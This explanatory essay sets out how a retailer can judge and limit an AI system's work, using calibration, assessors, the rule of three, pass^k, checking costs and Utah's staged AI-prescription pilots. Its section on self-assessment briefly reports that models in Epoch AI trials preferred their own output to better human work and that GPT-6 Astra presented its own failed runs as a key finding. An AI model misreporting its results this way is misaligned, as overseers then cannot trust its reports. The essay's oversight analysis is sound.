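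Good confidence levels must have a low calibration error and also separate likely successes from likely failures. If the system gave every price a confidence of 60%, it would be perfectly calibrated on these cases, because 60 of the 100 prices are good, but a buyer would learn nothing about which prices to check.

Reading 90% as 70% was right for these 100 prices, but it may not be right for other work, such as a clearance plan. Even for prices, the correction is approximate, because a success rate of 70% from 50 cases has a standard error of about 6 points.

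Leading models may not be reliable judges of their own work. In Epoch AI's trials, models preferred their own output to better work by people, and GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed runs as a key finding. Neither result measures calibration, because the models weren't attaching probabilities to answers. But a system that can't tell its weak work from better work is unlikely to give the weak work a low score. The chain should measure calibration on its own jobs, and again whenever the seller updates the model.

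### Accepting only the likely successes

The chain could also use an assessor, the separate model that predicts whether a system will succeed on an item. If the predicted chance of success is high enough, the chain would accept the system's result. Otherwise, it would send the job to a buyer. A stricter threshold lowers the error rate among accepted results but also lowers *coverage*, the share of jobs the system handles.

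Suppose an assessor sorts the same 100 pricing jobs into four groups by their chance of success. It gives 30 jobs a 90% chance, 30 a 70% chance, 20 a 40% chance and 20 a 20% chance. Suppose also that the success rate in each group exactly matches the prediction (the figures are invented).

| Lowest chance accepted | Coverage | Bad prices accepted | Error rate | Good prices rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
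| 20% | 100% | 40 | 40% | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 24 | 30% | 4 |
| 70% | 60% | 12 | 20% | 12 |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 10% | 33 |

To cut the error rate from 40% to 10%, the chain has to give up the system's prices on 70% of jobs, including more than half of the good ones. An error rate is almost meaningless without the coverage, because any seller can advertise a very low one by having the system decline nearly every job.

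The best threshold depends on what happens to the rejected jobs. Suppose a bad price costs the chain $40, a buyer's time costs $6 per price and the buyers get 25% of prices wrong. Handing a job to a buyer costs $6 + 0.25 × $40 = $16 on average. Using the system's price costs (1 − *p*) × $40 on average, where *p* is its chance of being right, so the system is the better choice when *p* is above 60%. If the managers ignored the buyers' mistakes, they would set the threshold at 85% and waste a lot of the buyers' time.

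With the 60% threshold, the system handles 60 jobs and gets 12 wrong, and the buyers handle 40 and get 10 wrong. That makes 22 wrong prices, compared with 25 if the buyers did every job and 40 if the system did. The benefit is smaller when the jobs that are hard for the system are also hard for buyers, as they often are.

This assessor is good. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks successes above failures, is 0.80, about the average for the assessors that Zhou and colleagues tested on new tasks. Those assessors did worse when the whole benchmark was new. An assessor also becomes outdated when the system changes, because it learned from the old version's failures.

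### Explanations and evidence from inside the model

A buyer may want to know why the system chose a price. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes a favourable case in which researchers used an AI system called BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19. It proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug. A graph of the system's data showed that the drug inhibits a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells. Biologists can investigate a claim like that, so it gives them more than the recommendation alone.

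But the support comes from the biology, not from the fact that the system gave a reason. If the kitchenware system explains that it chose $30 because the supermarket charges $31, the buyer can look up the supermarket's price, but then she is back to checking the result. An explanation she can't check may only make her more confident, as GPT-4's convincing reasons seem to have done with the consultants who chose the wrong brand. The written reasoning may not have produced the answer, since models often write steps that their answers don't depend on.

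Evidence from inside the model has a different weakness. Some tools highlight the parts of an input that influenced the output, such as "sneeze" and "headache" for a diagnosis of flu. Vandenburgh notes that it is usually unclear how a highlighted feature contributes to the decision. Durán adds that the model's workings can't justify its output by themselves, because they produced it.

Durán's example is a neural network from 2016 that classified people in ID photographs as criminals or non-criminals, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. When its makers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some pattern linking the photographs to the real labels. Listing the facial measurements it used would reveal that pattern but would not explain why the curve of a mouth should be evidence of a crime.

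Durán holds that the network could not justify calling anyone a criminal, however accurately it classified the photographs. This is in tension with computational reliabilism, which treats being right most of the time as central. He answers that reliability also needs support from sound scientific practice, which this network lacked. He raises a simpler objection only in passing, that the accuracy might not hold up on a larger and more varied set of photographs.

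Internal evidence is more useful for exposing bad results than for supporting good ones. Highlighting showed that the X-ray model was attending to the space above patients' shoulders, which is a good reason to doubt its diagnoses. A hospital could test this by cropping out that space and checking whether the diagnosis changes. A change would show that the model had relied on something irrelevant, but no change would rule out only that one problem.

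### Which grounds survive on unfamiliar work

The table ranks the grounds by how much support they still give when a job is unlike anything the system has done for the chain. The order of the middle three is a judgement, since nobody has compared them directly on the same jobs.

| Ground | On familiar work | On unfamiliar work |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the result | Very strong if the check covers what people want | Just as strong |
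| Assessor | Good | Weaker, but still better than guessing |
| Explanations and internal evidence | Good for finding faults | Still able to expose some faults |
| Stated confidence | Useful once corrected | Possibly useful for ranking, but the correction may not hold |
| Record on similar tasks | Strong | Almost none |

The record ranks last because there is no record for unfamiliar work. Yet people overextend it more readily than any other ground, as the consultants and the participants in the trust experiments did. The assessor ranks higher because Zhou and colleagues tested assessors on new work and found them less accurate but still useful.

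Results are hardest to judge when nobody can check them easily. Hsu, interviewed in Scientific American, contrasts mathematics problems that have one correct number with the work people want help with, where an answer may be mostly correct but contain some errors. A pricing strategy is even harder to check. Suppose the system proposes selling small frying pans at almost no profit to attract customers who will later buy whole sets. It may take a year to find out whether they do, and by then a rival shop may have closed or the price of steel may have changed.

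The managers can still confirm the strategy's costs, redo its arithmetic and see whether past buyers of small pans came back for sets. A mistake in any of these would be enough to reject the strategy, but finding none would not show that it will work.

They could also ask other models. In robustness analysis, agreement between differently built models counts as evidence, but the models have to differ in ways that matter. Claudius and its AI chief executive did not, and even models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. Disagreement is more informative because it shows the managers which assumption to investigate.

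A small trial would provide better evidence. The chain could use the strategy in three of its nine shops for three months and compare their profits with those of the other six. Suppose, for illustration, that a shop's quarterly profit normally varies by about 12% for reasons unrelated to pricing. The difference between the two groups would have a standard error of 12 × √(1/3 + 1/6), or about 8.5 percentage points. The trial would probably detect a 25% drop in profits, but a 5% gain would be too small to distinguish from luck.

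If the managers go ahead after that, they are relying on someone's judgement that the plan makes sense. That should be a named person who knows the trade and has agreed to answer for the decision. Durán and Formanek are right that expert opinion alone is weak evidence, but a buyer who has made that commitment can be trusted in the fuller sense, and she has a reason to stop the plan when the first bad figures arrive.

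## Setting limits on use from the observed failure rate

The buyer is responsible for the system's work but can't watch all of it, so its managers must decide which jobs the system may do alone, which ones a person must check, and which it may not do at all. Trial results can settle much of this, but a trial with no failures is easy to misread. Suppose the system answers 100 customers' questions about deliveries and gets every one right. (All the chain's figures are invented, as before.) Its observed failure rate is zero, but it would almost certainly get some questions wrong if it answered enough of them.

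### The rule of three

If the system fails on each job with probability *p*, and the jobs are independent, the chance of getting through *n* jobs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

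*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. After 100 clean trials the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 about 0.6%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who read about a complication rate of zero, or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. A surgeon with 40 trouble-free operations can rule out a complication rate above about 7.5%, which may still be too high to reassure the next patient. With one failure in *n* operations, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and with two, to about 6.3/*n*.

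The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the person marking the answers catches every failure. If the 100 questions were all about the same five late parcels, they count as far fewer than 100 independent trials. If the marker misses half the failures, the bound rises from 3% to 6%.

Trials also can't establish very low failure rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by trial alone would take three billion hours without such an error. If a mistake could ruin the chain, the managers should make it impossible instead of trying to show that it is rare. A spending cap on the system's bank card would block large orders, much as taking payment before ordering protected Claudius's shop from customers who didn't pay.

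### Bounds for each kind of task

Suppose the managers run 300 trials, 30 on each of ten kinds of job, and see no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%, for all the work together, but 3/30, or about 10%, for any single kind of job.

For an uneven system, the overall failure rate can be badly misleading, because the failures may all be in one kind of job. Suppose a system handles ten equally common kinds of job, and it fails on 9% of refunds but never on anything else. Its overall failure rate would be 0.9%. If 30 of the 300 trials were refunds, it would have a 6% chance (0.91³⁰) of passing every trial. If refunds then grew to 60% of the work after Christmas, the overall failure rate would rise to 5.4%. Gans's model describes this kind of shift.

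Lowering the bound to 1% for every kind of job would take 3,000 trials without a failure. Few retailers will run that many, so the managers should concentrate their trials on the jobs where a mistake is expensive.

They also shouldn't combine the ten separate bounds into an overall one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. Averaging the ten would give 10%, ten times the bound from the pooled trials, because it assumes that all ten kinds of job fail at their upper bounds at once. The separate bounds are for deciding what the system may do, but the pooled bound is better for estimating the total number of mistakes, as long as the mix of jobs stays the same.

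The evidence a pilot provides depends on what the testers count, as one in Utah shows. In that pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, a physician has to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system may renew drugs in that class by itself. If all 250 were right, the upper bound on the failure rate for that class would be 1.2%. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* instead describes immediate review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000, with no mention of classes. If so, the first stage averages little more than one patient per drug, and finding no errors would provide almost no evidence about any particular drug.

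In the pilot's first five months, the system generally agreed with physicians. But the sample was small and the company's own physicians did the judging, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has begun an independent review.

### How errors add up over a long job

A system that rarely fails on single steps can still fail often on whole jobs. If a job has 50 independent steps and the system gets each right 99% of the time, it gets all 50 right only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To finish 95% of such jobs without an error, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right, and showing that would take about 3,000 test steps without an error.

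This calculation underestimates the success rate for whole jobs if the system can recover from its errors. If it notices and repairs 80% of them before they do any harm, the effective failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the success rate for whole jobs rises to about 90%. The calculation is also too low if errors are concentrated in a few jobs. If the system opens the wrong file at the start of 1% of jobs and then gets every step in those jobs wrong, it succeeds at 99% of steps and completes 99% of jobs.

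The managers should therefore measure success on whole jobs instead of multiplying, and record how often the system recovers from mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends including recovery success in test reports, along with recurring failures and the severity of errors. Recovery is possible only while a step can still be undone. The system can correct a draft order for gloves at any time, but noticing the mistake helps little once the supplier has shipped 3,000 of them. If a person is going to approve one step of a job, it should be the last one before the result becomes hard to reverse.

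### Succeeding every time

Two systems can have the same success rate and be very different to work with. Suppose one has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any job, while the other always succeeds at 80% of jobs and always fails at the rest. If each system tries every job eight times, the first will get all eight attempts right on about 17% of jobs (0.8⁸), and the second on 80%.

Success on every one of *k* attempts is a common measure of reliability, usually written pass^k. If a system succeeds in *c* out of *n* runs at a task, the estimate is

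C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs. For *k* = 8 the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience. That is too pessimistic. If the true success rate is 80%, the chance is 17%. The formula is right on average over many sets of runs, but for a single task with ten runs it jumps from 2.2% to 20% to 100% as the successes go from eight to nine to ten.

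*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by the results of repeated runs, much as METR did for GPT-5. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all the tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so a high score is good only if the success rate is also high.

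Published results often lack this information. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many papers that report only the success rate on a first attempt, too often from a single run. Rabanser and colleagues did measure reliability, testing 15 models on two benchmarks, and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

Reliability is also uneven. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), an October test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, gave agents three attempts at each task, with tasks divided into "go", "divert" and "stop" tiers. On the stop tier, if GPT-6 Astra got a task right once, it got it right all three times. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on that tier and steadier on the go tier, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse pattern. On the divert tier, 11 of the 13 agents got no task right all three times, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so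 on 11% of tasks. An agent's reliability in one tier would have been a poor guide to its reliability in another.

### When a person should check

Checking a piece of work is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*,

where *p* is the failure rate, *L* is the loss from a mistake, *d* is the chance that the check catches it, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose 12% of the system's letters to suppliers are bad, a bad letter costs the chain $50, and a buyer who spends $2 worth of time on a letter catches 80% of the bad ones. Each check saves 0.12 × $50 × 0.8 = $4.80 on average, so the buyer should read every letter. Strictly, *L* should be the loss that a check avoids, after subtracting the cost of putting the mistake right.

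If the managers use an observed failure rate of zero, the rule wrongly implies that they should never check, so they should use the upper bound on the failure rate instead. Checking stops being worthwhile when *p* falls below *c*/(*Ld*), and by the rule of three it takes about 3*Ld*/*c* trials without a failure to show that *p* is that low.

| Job | Loss from a mistake | Chance of catching it | Cost of a check | Check above this failure rate | Clean trials before checks can stop |
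|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | $40 | 75% | $3 | 10% | 30 |
| Letters to suppliers | $50 | 80% | $2 | 5% | 60 |
| Reordering paper bags | $30 | 90% | $1 | 3.7% | 81 |
| Orders over $5,000 | $2,000 | 80% | $6 | 0.375% | 800 |

The system gets about 40% of prices wrong, so it won't get 30 in a row right, and a buyer has to keep checking them. It might qualify to reorder paper bags on its own within a few months. At two large orders a week, 800 trials without an error would take nearly eight years, so the managers can decide that a person will always approve those orders.

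The chance of catching a mistake is the figure people are most likely to guess wrong. Someone who has approved 200 good letters may skim the next one. The managers can measure this chance by slipping 20 letters with known mistakes into a month's work and counting how many the buyer finds. Where the rule says checks can stop, the managers should still read a small random sample, or nobody will notice if the system gets worse.

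### A weaker system with predictable failures

Setting limits this way treats failures within a kind of job as random. If people can tell in advance which jobs the system will fail, they can do those jobs themselves and leave the rest unchecked. Prunty and colleagues therefore argue that a less capable system with systematic failures is much easier to deploy than a more accurate one with unpredictable failures, which force people to review everything. Rabanser and colleagues, drawing on safety engineering, agree that failing in expected ways is better than failing rarely but unpredictably.

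Whether this is true depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose the chain gets 100 special orders a month. A buyer can handle one for $6 and never makes a mistake. The stronger system gets 5 of the 100 wrong, at random. The weaker one gets 20 wrong, always the orders that involve two suppliers, which anyone can recognise. Checking an order costs $3 and catches four mistakes in five. When a mistake is caught, the buyer redoes the order for $6.

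| Arrangement | Monthly cost if a mistake costs $10 | Monthly cost if a mistake costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer handles every order | $600 | $600 |
| Stronger system, no checks | $50 | $2,500 |
| Stronger system, every order checked | $334 | $824 |
| Weaker system, buyer takes the 20 hard orders | $120 | $120 |

When mistakes are cheap, the stronger system is the better choice, and the buyer doesn't need to know where it will fail. The weaker system becomes cheaper once a mistake costs more than $24. If a mistake costs $500, the stronger system is worse than having no AI, even if the buyer checks every order.

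The weaker system's advantage depends on how well it does the other 80 orders. If it also gets 2% of them wrong, at random, the buyer has to check them all too, and the monthly cost rises from $120 to about $528. That is not much better than having the buyer do everything. The managers would need 150 trials without a failure on one-supplier orders to conclude that the failure rate is below 2%. They might also find that the stronger system's mistakes have a pattern after all, by using an assessor or looking carefully at the five failures. So Prunty and Rabanser are right about expensive mistakes only if someone has tested the supposedly safe jobs as carefully as the risky ones.

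### Utah's staged permission for AI prescriptions

A second Utah pilot began on October 5, 2026, with an AI system from Nolla Health issuing first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne in adults. The system's permissions widen in three stages. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), quoting the company, reports that two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews only a sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a physician. ABC News describes a 10% sample each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly samples.

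To reach the next stage, the system has to agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state has to give written approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also recommends setting such thresholds in advance, which is good practice because it prevents a company from adjusting the standard to fit its results.

If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, then by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. That bound applies to the system and the physicians together, since the physicians would have stopped any dangerous prescription they noticed. The system prescribes alone only in the second stage, where 500 patients without a serious adverse event would give a bound of 0.6%, or one patient in 167. Serious reactions to acne creams are probably much rarer than that whoever prescribes them, so this result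 would rule out a very dangerous system but wouldn't show that the system is as safe as a doctor. It also couldn't rule out harms that take longer to appear than the stage lasts, which may be only eight weeks.

Agreement with physicians is more informative at this scale, because disagreements are common enough to count. But with only 100 patients, the result could still depend heavily on luck. If physicians would disagree with 8% of the system's prescriptions in the long run, and the state counts one prescription per patient, the system would still have an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement in the first stage. The physicians overseeing the pilot are also not entirely independent, since one of them is the company's chief medical adviser.

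Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the same adviser as saying that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Thousands of cases can fix an average quite precisely, but the average doesn't show which patients are in the other 4%. The system works partly from photographs of the face, so it might do worse on some skin tones. If 10 of the first 100 patients had very dark skin and all of them did well, the failure rate for such patients could still be as high as 26%. (With so few trials, the exact formula gives a noticeably lower bound than 3/*n*.)

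Sampling in the third stage will miss most individual mistakes. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and two are wrong in a way that no patient notices. A 10% sample has only about a 19% chance of including at least one of them. But it would soon reveal a system that had started getting one prescription in ten wrong.

The limits on what the system may do probably protect patients more than these numbers do. It can choose only from preapproved treatments, and clinicians handle any treatment that isn't applied to the skin. The state's contract with the company, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), covers only the services in the company's proposal, and all parties must approve any change in a signed document. A wrong acne cream may irritate the skin or do nothing, but the same failure rate would be alarming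 for heart drugs.

### When to assess again

A record of trials without failures applies only to the system and the work that were tested. The managers should test again after any of four kinds of change.

A new version of the model is the most obvious reason to restart the count of clean trials from zero, because an update that improves the average can still introduce mistakes in a job that the old version always got right. The managers can reduce the testing this requires by keeping their old cases and running the new version on them first. They don't have to study the chain's work again, because organisations can update the profile of a system and the profile of a job separately, as Prunty and colleagues point out.

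New tools can change the consequences of a mistake even when the model stays the same. If the system used to suggest prices and can now publish them on the website, its failure rate may not change, but no buyer reviews a bad price before customers see it. Before switching the tool on, the managers should recalculate which jobs need checks.

A change in the mix of tasks is easier to miss because nobody announces it, so the managers should keep counting the jobs of each type. If refunds rise from 10% of the work to 30%, they should run more trials on refunds and recalculate the overall failure rate, even if no customer has complained.

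The last trigger is a cluster of errors, and the managers should decide beforehand how many errors make a cluster. Suppose the system writes 40 letters a week and normally gets 5% wrong, or two a week. It would get six or more wrong by chance in only about one week in 70, so six is a sensible threshold. Three bad letters to the same supplier should also count, even if the week's total looks normal, because they suggest a shared cause.

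Utah collects the evidence for such alarms by requiring monthly reports on performance, safety and adverse events, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The state also asks applicants how they would return to an earlier stage if results got worse, according to the department's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*. The kitchenware chain can also return to an earlier stage. After six bad letters in a week, a buyer goes back to approving every letter before it is sent, and the system has to complete 60 clean trials again.
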